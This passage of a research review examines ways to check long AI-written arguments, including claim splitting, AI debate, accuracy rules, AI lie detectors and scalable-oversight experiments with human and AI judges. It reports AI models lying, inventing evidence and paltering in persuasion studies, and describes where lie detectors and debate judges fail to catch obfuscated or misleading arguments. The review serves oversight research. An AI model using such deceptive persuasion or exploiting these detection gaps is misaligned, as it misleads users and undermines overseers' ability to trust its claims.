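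The measure of success was an F1 score, which rises when a checker finds more of the true and false claims, falls when it raises false alarms, and equals 1 for a perfect checker.

| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.56 |
| The parts with correct labels, and all the evidence repeated for each part | 0.59 |
| The parts with correct labels, and only the matching evidence for each | 0.63 |
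| The parts with labels predicted by the model, and only the matching evidence for each | 0.60 |
| The parts with labels predicted by the model, and all the evidence repeated for each part | 0.43 |

The last two figures come from a smaller set of rumours and varied more between runs. Splitting claims clearly helped only when each part came with correct labels and its own evidence. With repeated evidence and predicted labels, the model did worse than without splitting. On a second collection of claims covering many topics, splitting without evidence matched to each part lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.69.

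The third row is also discouraging, because the model often reached the wrong verdict on the whole rumour even when it had the right verdict and evidence for every part. Some parts stayed unverified, which may explain some of these errors, but combining the verdicts seems to be hard in itself.

When the model had to label the parts, it recognized only 31% of the false ones. Suppose a spot checker recognized flaws at the same rate. In an argument with 100 flawed steps in 1,000, 20 checks would find at least one flaw 47% of the time, compared with 88% if the checker recognized every flaw it examined. If only one of the 1,000 steps were flawed, the checker would miss it 69% of the time even after checking every step. This comparison is rough because the test set had only about 20 false parts, and larger models would probably do better.

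Akhter and colleagues recommend that a checker leave a part unverified when in doubt, because wrong verdicts on parts carry over to the verdict on the whole claim. Their figures only weakly support this advice. A more cautious checker left 35% of the parts unverified, compared with 16% for Qwen, but verdicts on whole rumours scored slightly lower with it, at 0.58 against 0.60. It also recognized only 4% of the false parts.

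### Finding the first error

Some researchers ask a model to read an argument from the beginning and report the first mistake, without using outside sources. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes instructions for such a "first error finder". The model must check that each step is correct and follows from earlier ones, and stop as soon as it finds an error or an unjustified leap. This standard is sensible for a proof, but nearly every step in a forecast of bus ridership would fail it, so the model would stop early even if the forecast were good.

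Checking a formal proof one step at a time can help a model catch mistakes it made while writing the proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested models on problems in a very simple logical language in which a program can check every step. Models often made faulty inferences in their proofs that they rejected when they saw the same inferences alone. In an obfuscated argument, however, the flawed step may look plausible even on its own.

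Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, measured how well models locate errors in longer and messier material. They collected records of AI agents repairing software, operating computers and analyzing biological data, and had people mark the first mistake in each failed run. Six models then read the records and tried to find those mistakes.

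| Type of run | Average steps | Best model's success at finding the exact first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Biological data analysis | 10 | 63% |
| Software repair | 28 | 27% |
| Computer use | 33 | 32% |

The models often named a step close to the right one. In the software runs, GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 22% of cases and a step within three of it in 49%. That would help a programmer who can test the nearby steps. The records are not arguments, though, and even most of the long ones have far fewer steps than the councillor's 200. The result for biological data is based on only 38 failed runs.

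Rahman and colleagues found that models could notice that a run had failed more easily than they could locate the mistake. On the long runs, the best F1 scores for noticing failure were 70% for software and 88% for computer use. These are only slightly better than the 68% and 86% that a judge would have scored by flagging every run, because about half of the software runs and three quarters of the computer-use runs in the benchmark had failed.

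These results give the chances *t* and *f* if we assume that a model endorses every run it doesn't flag. On the software runs, GPT-5.5 endorsed 45% of the correct runs and 18% of the failed ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 endorsed 83% and 68%. Someone who starts out 50% confident that a run is correct should become about 72% confident if GPT-5.5 endorses it, but only about 55% confident if Claude Opus 4.6 does. Both models endorsed correct runs more often than failed ones, but nobody had built the failed runs to fool them.

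The researchers also trained a small model, Scout, on records with the errors already marked. Scout located errors better than the much larger models, including in biological data it had not seen in training. When Scout chose among several attempts at the same computer task, the success rate rose from 82% to 90%. So models can learn to locate errors, at least in familiar kinds of work. But the training data came from people who could find the errors themselves. When no expert can find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, no one can label it for training. The only alternative is to plant known flaws in arguments and hope that a model trained on those will find others.

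### Rootclaim and the origin of COVID-19

In a public debate about the origin of COVID-19, capable people checked all the parts themselves. Rootclaim, a project led by Saar Wilf, uses probabilities to analyze disputed questions. It starts with the odds of one hypothesis against another and multiplies them by a factor for each piece of evidence. The factor is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Rootclaim concluded that the virus had probably escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Wilf offered to stake $100,000 on a judged debate about it.

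Peter Miller defended a natural origin, in which the virus passed to people from animals. According to *Practically-A-Book Review*, Scott Alexander's account of the debate on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the two sides argued over three sessions before two judges, who decided separately. Both ruled for Miller in 2024.

Alexander compared the participants' analyses side by side. In one version of the comparison, four estimates produce the starting odds, and 23 other factors represent the evidence. Participants entered 1 for evidence they thought made no difference.

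| | Starting odds for a lab leak | Factor for first known cases at the market | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilf | 80 to 1 | 0.5 | 533 to 1 for a lab leak |
| Alexander | 16 to 1 | 0.002 | 17 to 1 for a natural origin |
| Judge Will | 165 to 1 | 0.001 | 285 to 1 for a natural origin |
| Judge Eric | 128 to 1 | 0.0005 | 1,302 to 1 for a natural origin |

Wilf's final odds differ from Judge Eric's by a factor of almost 700,000. Miller's odds of more than 10<sup>20</sup> to 1 for a natural origin would make the range far wider, but Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* reports that Miller did not mean them seriously.

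The judges' final odds were fairly close, but they disagreed sharply about some of the parts. The Wuhan institute had no known virus that researchers could have made COVID from, and Judge Eric set the factor for this at 0.5, while Judge Will set it at 0.01. Judge Eric entered 1 for an unusual feature of the virus's genome, and Judge Will entered 0.017. They differed in the other direction on other factors, which partly canceled out these differences and made the judges seem to agree more than they did if one looked only at the final odds.

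The judges did not put much weight on the calculations. Judge Eric wrote 30,000 words about the evidence but added that he was not convinced such a calculation was appropriate. Judge Will thought these methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity" and tend to hide intuition in the choice of data and values.

Wilf's main reply was that the judges had misused the numbers. He argued that people should rarely assign odds as extreme as 10,000 to 1, because the reasoning behind them may be wrong. For example, an innocent person's DNA may have a one-in-a-billion chance of matching a sample, but a laboratory mistake or a planted object is far more likely. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (Wilf, 2024), he wrote that Rootclaim had deliberately avoided extreme figures against a natural origin, while Miller had used them against a lab leak. Wilf thought that when the judges could not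 decide between the two sides, they settled on something like an average, which favored the side with the more extreme numbers.

Multiplying people's estimates favors the side that gives bolder estimates, whichever conclusion is true. This is a weakness of the method whether or not it affected the debate. Suppose each side has one piece of evidence worth 1,000 to 1, so the two should cancel. If the first side cautiously reports 20 to 1 and the second reports the full 1,000 to 1, the product favors the second side by 50 to 1.

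Too much caution also distorts the result. Alexander imagined a list of 100 far-fetched reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow. Someone who refuses to be more than 99% sure that each one won't happen, and multiplies these figures, will conclude that the sun has at most a 37% chance of rising. There is no general rule for how far to moderate an estimate.

Multiplication can also count the same consideration twice. Alexander's example was a pair of odd choices that a laboratory would have had to make about one part of the virus. If one choice has a probability of 1 in 10 and the other 1 in 20, multiplying them gives 1 in 200. But researchers who make one odd choice may be pursuing an unusual plan that includes the other. If half of those who made the first choice would also make the second, the probability of both is 1 in 20. A tool that judges each part of a claim separately can't detect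 that one part makes another more likely.

Miller was also much better prepared. Wilf conceded during the debate that Miller knew far more about the subject, but thought the judges had lost sight of the big picture while Miller won arguments over details. Because the two sides were not equally informed, the outcome cannot show whether this kind of debate is truth-asymmetric.

Much of the dispute is about the third column of the table. Miller reasoned that about one in 10,000 residents of Wuhan worked at the market, so a leak that could surface anywhere had about a one in 10,000 chance of surfacing there. Wilf replied that a natural outbreak also had less than a 3% chance of starting there, and that it was overconfident to put the chance after a leak below 1%. The two probabilities would then be fairly similar, and an outbreak at the market would be almost no evidence for either origin. If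 Wilf had used Judge Eric's factor for the market and kept all his other numbers, his odds of 533 to 1 for a lab leak would have become about 2 to 1 for a natural origin.

The debate did not change Wilf's mind, and Rootclaim's updated analysis put the probability of a lab leak even higher. In *COVID origins debate* (Wilf, 2024), his response to Alexander, he complained that Alexander had not had enough time to examine the analysis. He also wrote that critics should either find the mistake in Rootclaim's reasoning about the market or accept its conclusion. Weissman's *Open Letter to Scott Alexander* also disputed Alexander's use of probabilities, both line by line and in its general method.

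Wilf's demand is fair only if a competent critic can find any mistake with reasonable effort. Rootclaim's analysis has only 27 numbers, so people can examine every one, and breaking it into parts did show them where they disagreed most. They still had to judge what the market cases meant, and that question was hard enough to need its own debate.

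## Tools that allow the AI to say only accurate things

Besides checking finished arguments for errors, developers can restrict the AI that helps write them, so that it makes only accurate statements. This should hurt someone arguing for a false conclusion more than someone arguing for a true one. A lobbyist who wants to present a failing congestion charge as a success will probably need a false figure or an invented study, and an AI that follows the rule won't supply it. An honest analyst needs neither, so the rule should lower *f*, the chance that people accept a false conclusion, and leave *t* almost unchanged.

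### Instructions, training and tests

The easiest way to require an AI to say only accurate things is to write that rule into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Developers can also train a model to be accurate, or test models and publish the results.

Forethought's pedantic mode relies on tests in which software would extract every claim that a careful reader could reasonably attribute to the model, then score each one against sources. The debater who used "the iceberg" in two senses would score badly, because the debater's sentence was false in one of them.

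Forethought suggests building such a test for a few subjects first, as part of a public set of tests for what it calls epistemic virtues. In a "flip test", the tester changes which company or ideology holds a position, leaves everything else the same, and sees whether the model's judgment changes. Another test penalizes hedging that hides what the model is committed to. This matters for an accuracy rule because a model could otherwise avoid saying anything false by hedging everything.

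Forethought expects developers to improve what they can measure. It doubts that most people would look at the rankings, so it would write them for journalists and others who would. It also suggests changing the tests from time to time, since developers may otherwise learn to score well without becoming more trustworthy.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested an accuracy rule directly in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. They ran three experiments with 2,724 Americans and preregistered their main analyses. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75. GPT-4o was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and the participant then rated it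 again. The theories stand in for false claims, although the researchers point out that some conspiracy theories are true.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the instructions allowed it to lie and invent evidence. The second used the standard model with nearly the same instructions. In the third, the standard model had to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. Another AI model with web search then rated the claims' accuracy from 0 to 100.

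| Model and rule | Belief after arguments for the theory | Belief after arguments against it | Accuracy of claims for the theory | Accuracy of claims against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, lying allowed | +13.7 | −12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| Standard model, lying allowed | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| Standard model, accurate arguments only | +4.8 | −11.2 | 90 | 91 |

In the first two experiments, which had no accuracy rule, the AI's arguments for and against conspiracy theories did not differ statistically significantly in how far they shifted beliefs on average, so the results showed no advantage for truth. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, because the standard model argued for conspiracy theories as readily as the altered one.

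Very large shifts were more common when the arguments favored the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard arguments for it. Costello and colleagues think truth may have an advantage in producing big or lasting changes of mind, but they noticed this pattern only after the experiment and call for more research.

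The accuracy rule gave truth a clear advantage. Arguments against the theories stayed about as effective as before, while arguments for them lost more than half their effect.

Part of this loss came from the model failing to argue for its assigned side, which happened in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to support a theory. It often began by supporting the theory, then presented accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations, so it must have risen by about 8 points in the other 85% to produce the overall average of +4.8. The paper describes the effect in that 85% as a 67% reduction from the second experiment, but 8 is about 67% of the second experiment's 11.9, so the figure seems to be the share of the effect that remained. If so, the rule made the arguments about a third less persuasive, and nearly half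 of the total drop in the effect came from the model abandoning its side.

Participants did not seem to notice that they were talking to a worse source. In the first two experiments, they rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them, and their trust in AI rose more after they heard the arguments in favor. People who choose a tool by how convincing it seems could therefore easily choose a dishonest one, which is a reason to want public tests.

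The false beliefs were easy to correct. After the arguments for a theory, participants learned that the AI might have misled them, and another copy of the model rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 17.7 points in the first experiment and 14.6 in the second, ending below its starting level both times. The conditions favored correction, because it came immediately and the correcting model could read the whole earlier conversation. That model also had specific false statements to rebut, which a model correcting an obfuscated argument might not have.

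### More claims and less accuracy

A persuader may not need falsehoods on political questions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be persuasive. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

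Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also tried generating at least a dozen replies at each turn and sending the one a second model predicted would be most persuasive. On open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

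Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that the falsehoods themselves persuaded people. Once they took the total number of claims into account, more inaccurate claims were not associated with greater persuasion. They also told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the errors may have been a side effect of making so many claims.

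If falsehoods add so little, an accuracy rule should weaken a persuader only slightly, yet it cut the conspiracy side's effect by more than half. The most likely explanation is the type of question. People arguing about a new tax can find plenty of true facts for either side, partly because the dispute is about values, but someone arguing that governments control people with chemicals sprayed from aircraft can find far fewer. The rule therefore seriously handicaps a persuader only when true facts that support the conclusion are scarce. They are not scarce for the congestion charge, because some cities will have had good results and others bad ones.

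We can't expect listeners to enforce a rule that the AI say only accurate things. In the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems persuaded people more effectively than elite debaters did. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the message length and speed of a human, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. A persuader's share of inaccurate claims was also almost unrelated to whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

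Listeners do better when they already know something about the question. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for an assigned answer and was free to lie. Each student had five conversations, the first about a question they had answered confidently and the last about one they had been very unsure of. In two experiments combined, when the model disagreed with the student in the first conversation, it won 84% of the arguments if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. For disagreements in the last conversation, the figures from the first experiment were 76% when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

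In the second experiment, the students never learned the correct answers. A model that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations won the last one 89% of the time, compared with 90% for a model that had always been right. So people noticed falsehoods best on questions where they least needed a reasoning aid.

### Misleading with true statements

Even a model that makes only accurate statements can mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) calls the use of literally true statements to mislead "paltering". This is probably how the model kept some of its influence in the third conspiracy experiment. Its claims for the theories were almost as accurate as its claims against them, but belief in the theories still rose. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model emphasized suggestive facts, left out context, and placed true claims side by side to imply something false. A fact-checker that examines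 one claim at a time would miss this.

Even an ordinary business goal can distort how a model presents facts. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) wrote 160 scenarios in which someone must make a decision, such as whether to accept a financial product. Each included three facts in favor and three against, all true within the scenario. Twelve model configurations wrote a neutral summary of the facts, and then one for an institution with a goal such as raising enrollment, with no instruction to mislead anyone.

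The models rarely left out unfavorable facts. Even in the worst case, the institution's goal shifted the balance by only about one fact in every ten summaries. The goal had more influence on order and wording. Favorable facts tended to come earlier, and the models described the facts in language that suited the institution. For example, calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900" keeps the number accurate but makes it sound small. On a scale from −1 to 1, the wording moved between 0.15 and 0.30 toward the institution's goal, depending on the model. A shift of 0.2 is equivalent to one in five mentions of a fact changing from neutral to favorable. These measures cover only the texts, so the effect on readers' decisions is unknown.

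Pedantic mode might catch the word "just", because a careful reader could take it as a claim that the cost is low. Catching a misleading selection of facts is harder. Giannouris and colleagues could measure omissions because they had a complete list of six relevant facts, but the councillor has no such list for the congestion analysis. To make one, someone would have to know which other cities had tried a charge and which results mattered, and a person who knew that would have little need for the tool.

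### Steps that are probably true

The false claims in the conspiracy experiments were easy to check. A model with web search could rate them in bulk, and GPT-4o could apparently identify which ones to avoid when instructed to be accurate. An obfuscated argument contains much less that an accuracy rule could exclude. None of these experiments included one, so what follows is an inference from their results.

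A model can present every basic step of an obfuscated argument without saying anything it believes to be false, because each step is probably true as far as the model can tell. Even a rule that required 99.9% confidence in every step would allow the whole 1,024-step logical argument, and it would block almost any honest forecast of how drivers will behave. Letting the model add "probably" to uncertain steps would allow honest forecasts but also flawed ones, because a statement that something is probable can be accurate even when the thing turns out to be false.

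An accuracy rule is easier to apply to the claims higher up in the argument. A model that knows the conclusion is false can't be confident of both claims directly below it. A rule against defending anything the model thought was false, even if it could not find the flaw, would stop the argument if it covered these claims and the conclusion. In the problem about the ball and the pole, a model that relied on conservation of energy could not argue that the ball speeds up.

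The third conspiracy experiment did not forbid the model to defend conclusions it thought were false. Its instructions told the model to argue accurately even if the conspiracy "did not actually occur". But in some conversations the model ended up arguing against the theory, which gives some idea of what such a rule might achieve. The model could do this because accurate facts pointed clearly away from the theory. The facts about a congestion charge would be less decisive, and a model that chose a plausible assumption at every uncertain point might believe its own forecast even if it was wrong. The rule would not prevent sincere mistakes of this kind.

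Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a model was following the rule. Suppose a model argues that the charge will pay for itself. If the councillor could check that conclusion, they could easily suspect a violation, but they would have little need for the rule. Otherwise, they could detect a violation only by finding out what the model believes.

Current lie detectors for language models are not good enough to ensure that an AI says only accurate things. Some use a second model to read the transcript, while others use probes, which look for signs of falsehood or deception in a model's internal activity. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), transcript reading was the best method overall in a test called Liars' Bench, but it could not detect lies that depended on what the model knew, such as when a model defends a conclusion it privately thinks is false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie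 Detectors* (2026) evaluated eight existing probes and found that each failed at least one of three new tests. Many also missed falsehoods when the model played a character such as a conspiracy theorist.

A version of Forethought's flip test might catch some violations. An outsider could ask the same model the same question in a new conversation, without giving it a side to defend. If the model puts the chance that the charge will pay for itself at 20%, but confidently tells the councillor that it will, the outsider has found a violation without knowing the true answer. This would catch a careless lobbyist who uses a public model, but not one who has trained a private model to give the same answer in both conversations. A model whose actual estimate is wrong would also pass.

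## Tools that set a second AI to find the flaw

A model that follows an accuracy rule can still make an honest mistake, but a second AI with a reason to look for the mistake might find it. Such a tool would give the congestion analysis to an opponent, an AI that picks out the weakest step and shows it to the councillor, who would then check one step instead of 200. This should favor truth because the opponent can point to a real flaw when the conclusion is false, but has to make up an objection that the advocate can answer when it is true.

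### How an opponent leads a judge to the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a code review. One AI submits a large change to a program, and a second AI reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the function on that input and argues that the value is right. The reviewer then disputes one step of the trace, where the function relies on a library of ready-made code. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge looks up the version number and decides the debate without reading the program.

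This can greatly reduce the judge's work. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers in a very long range. Suppose the range runs up to about a billion. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false too, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 30 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to do 30 small sums and check whether that number is prime.

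Irving and colleagues used the theory of computation to describe how far this method could reach. Their judge is a "polynomial-time" algorithm, meaning its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, it can answer only fairly easy questions. With one adviser, it can also settle questions whose answers come with a short proof, a class known as NP. With two debaters who always play perfectly and have enough turns, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of everything a computer can work out with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe. One example is perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A novice who can't tell whether a move is good can still count the score after two perfect players have finished the game.

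The paper called this an analogy, because real debaters don't play perfectly and human judges are less reliable than algorithms. Still, the analogy suggested that a judge could supervise reasoning far too long to read.

### Debaters with limited computing power

Bob can win the debate about primes only if he knows the true count for every range that comes up. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so he can compute these counts. If he could only estimate them, he would face the same problem as the debaters with the long list described earlier, whose opponent spread a small error too thinly to detect.

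Barnes and Christiano had expected real debaters to have limited power, but had hoped that an AI's own concepts would let it go straight to the bad step in an argument that would be impossibly long if written out for a person. After the physics debates, they concluded that this was too optimistic. If the honest debater has limited resources, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that someone could verify with those same resources.

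In complexity theory terms, the set of questions whose answers can be trusted shrinks from PSPACE to MA, short for Merlin-Arthur. Merlin supplies a proof, and Arthur, who has limited time but may toss coins, checks it. A question belongs to MA if Arthur nearly always accepts a good proof of the right answer and nearly always rejects any proof of a wrong one. Spot checks work on these questions, provided that the checker has as much computing power as the debater.

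Despite this serious loss, an AI opponent can still help. It can read all 200 steps of the congestion analysis, and probably 200,000, in less time than the councillor needs for ten. If it finds a flaw, the councillor has to check only that step. The opponent therefore lets the councillor judge any argument the AI could check by itself. Barnes and Christiano point out that with enough computing power to check that many steps, one could also skip the debate. Both sides could write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through them.

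Doubly-efficient debate, an earlier set of rules by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, is designed so that an honest debater with limited computing power can win, but each side has to write out a complete argument that a person could judge. In the code example, the coder would have to document how and why every piece of the program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The honest side then doesn't have to search for a flaw it can't find, but the debate loses much of the brevity that made it attractive.

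The code review succeeded because the reviewer knew which function to challenge. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a harder case, in which a programmer puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. An experienced reviewer will be fairly sure it contains bugs but may not be able to point to one, and the programmer probably can't either.

### Quoting from a hidden text

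Many debate experiments gave the debaters evidence that a judge could hardly dispute. In the 2018 test by Irving and colleagues, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and two AI agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. The agents could pick misleading pixels but could not alter them. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

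Later researchers replaced the image with a long text that only the debaters could read. Judges answered questions about the text after seeing the debaters' arguments and, in some studies, quotations from it. Parrish and colleagues (2022) tried this with human debaters who had only one or two turns each, and found no significant improvement in the judges' accuracy.

Longer exchanges did better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were more accurate after debates. Many of the judges' errors in consultancies arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, according to a summary in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). Kenton, Janzer and colleagues note in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in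 RLAIF* (2026) that debate had this advantage with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reported that human judges without special knowledge reached up to 88% accuracy after AI debates. The judges did better when the debaters on both sides were more persuasive, which is an encouraging sign that debate favors truth. However, the debaters could refute a false statement about the text they were debating by quoting it.

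In some tests in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), weaker AI models judged debates between stronger ones on subjects including mathematics, programming and logic, and the judges had the same information as the debaters. Debate did not consistently beat asking the judge the question directly. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as the debaters.

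Debate helps less when the judge can see the text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) plausibly concludes that some of the earlier gains probably came from fetching evidence, not from better checking of arguments. Fetching evidence helps a councillor who doesn't know what happened when other cities tried a charge, but it does little against an obfuscated argument, which the councillor can already read in full.

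### Two experiments with human judges

Michael, Khan and their colleagues tested judges on texts that nobody had strong feelings about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people had already made up their minds. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about it and 34 skeptics, who judged 121 short factual claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o argued both sides of each debate and one randomly assigned side of each consultancy, with relevant sources to cite. Each exchange lasted three rounds, during which the judge could ask questions.

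Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. The benefit of a second AI was clearest for judges with mainstream views, whose accuracy was 71.1% after debates and about 56% after consultancies. Skeptics improved after both, and the difference between the two could have been due to chance.

If a judge's acceptance counts as an endorsement, the consultancies give *t* and *f* for a tool that argues only one side: *t* is the judges' acceptance rate when the adviser was right, and *f* is the rate when the adviser was wrong. In a debate, the AI argues for both the true and the false conclusion, so *t* is the judges' accuracy and *f* is their error rate.

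| | *t* | *f* | Chance that a conclusion the judge accepts is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before consultancy | 62% | 39% | 61% |
| After consultancy | 84% | 63% | 57% |
| Before debate | 63% | 37% | 63% |
| After debate | 70% | 30% | 70% |

The last column assumes that true and false conclusions are equally common. A single adviser raised *t* considerably but raised *f* even more, so the judges' verdicts became slightly less informative. With an opponent, *t* rose only slightly and *f* fell.

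Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the truth, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Stating 50% confidence on every question would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies.

False claims in this experiment took little effort to refute. One good study was enough to settle most claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones, and each debater had the relevant literature at hand. When Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the debaters' methods, the most common was conflicting evidence, which appeared in 67% of cases.

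Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, removed the source texts. They wrote pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and arranged for about half the judges in each group to start with a false general belief about the topic. For example, a judge might believe that supersonic aircraft never existed, and then have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial or a test flight. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one answer in three turns of at most 100 words each. The experiment had five versions and 507 participants, each of whom saw only one exchange.

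Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After a consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change easily explained by chance. The 16-point gain is weaker evidence for debate than its size suggests, because the debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group and so had more room to improve. With around 90 judges, a final accuracy of 57.6% is also hard to distinguish from guessing. When Carro and colleagues asked another group a different question on the same topic, accuracy after the debate was 58.4%, again not significantly better than chance.

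Combining judges' votes improved accuracy more than having judges discuss the debates. A vote weighted by confidence was 45.8% correct before the debates and 65.3% correct afterward. Judges who discussed a debate in small groups were 63.0% accurate before the discussion and 62.2% accurate after it. In the pooled results, judges were 61.3% accurate overall, but 75.0% accurate when they put their confidence at 85 or higher. Only 28% of judgments reached that level, so a tool that reported only confident verdicts would be sounder but much less complete.

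Carro and colleagues describe their task as structurally simple because it was hard only for people who did not know the subject. One fact was enough to refute a false statement about the accident, although without a source the judge had to decide whose fact to believe. The two debaters also had only 600 words between them, too few for an argument with hundreds of steps.

### AI critics and AI judges

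A public tool may not have people to judge its debates. Its makers could have a cheaper AI read each exchange and give a verdict, but this works only for some combinations of models.

In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, one AI proposed a solution to a programming problem or a grid puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution. In the comparison without a critic, the proposer defended its own answer. This is fairer than a comparison in which an adviser has to argue for something it would reject, because a lone adviser, whether a person or a model, looks worse when assigned a false position than it would in ordinary use.

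The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models. In those pairs, the judge endorsed wrong solutions less often (*f* fell by between 7 and 10 percentage points) and rejected correct ones about as often as before (*t* stayed nearly the same). In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

Elasky and colleagues think that two conditions separate the successes from the failures. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. In the two unsuccessful pairs, judges did much less checking of their own once they had a critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the successful pairs also used the most capable models. Still, the results suggest that before releasing a tool, its makers should measure whether the critic outperforms its users and whether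 those users still do any checking of their own.

A single independent critique gave most of the benefit and rounds of rebuttal added nothing, which would make such a tool cheaper to run. However, the critique worked on programs that no one had written to hide their bugs, and whose flaws are easy to demonstrate once found. A critic can name an input on which the program fails, and the judge can follow the program on that input.

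AI judges did less well with the short debates of Carro and colleagues. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may have been chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, did worse with a skilled advocate arguing for the wrong answer than with no help, falling from 72.3% to 47.5%. The relevant facts were probably in the models' training data, so they could often answer correctly before the debate and had little to gain from it.

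Asking several AI judges to confer can favor error. Carro and colleagues instructed some judges to start from a true belief and others from a false one, then had panels of seven discuss each debate. When all seven were copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6%. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion favored the truth. The mixed panels also had different personas, and the judges may have treated their assigned beliefs as orders, so it is unclear what caused the improvement. But if a tool polls seven copies of one model, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

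### Experiments too small to find the problem

None of these studies includes a debater who sets out to build an obfuscated argument. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving wrote that the experiments since the original work on obfuscation had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". He thought this had discouraged detailed empirical work. He wanted datasets that would deliberately probe obfuscated arguments, and more experiments with people.

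Simple arithmetic supports him. If dishonest debaters used obfuscation to win one extra debate in every 20, accuracy would drop by five percentage points. A study with 90 judges measures accuracy only to within about ten points either way, so it would usually miss the drop. A larger study wouldn't help if every debate were too short to contain an obfuscated argument.

Barnes, replying to Irving, asked for better-informed and well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question. She also wanted to set a high standard for success, with the judge getting the right answer "with very high reliability". She argued that researchers who aim only to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin need many participants, so each debate has to be cheap and shallow. Irving agreed that the high standard had set her experiments apart from some of the later ones. Her team had aimed for judges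 who were right more than 90% of the time. Judges in the study by Khan and colleagues fell just short of that, at 88%, even with the advantage of a quotable text. The judges of the COVID-19 claims were wrong in three debates out of ten.

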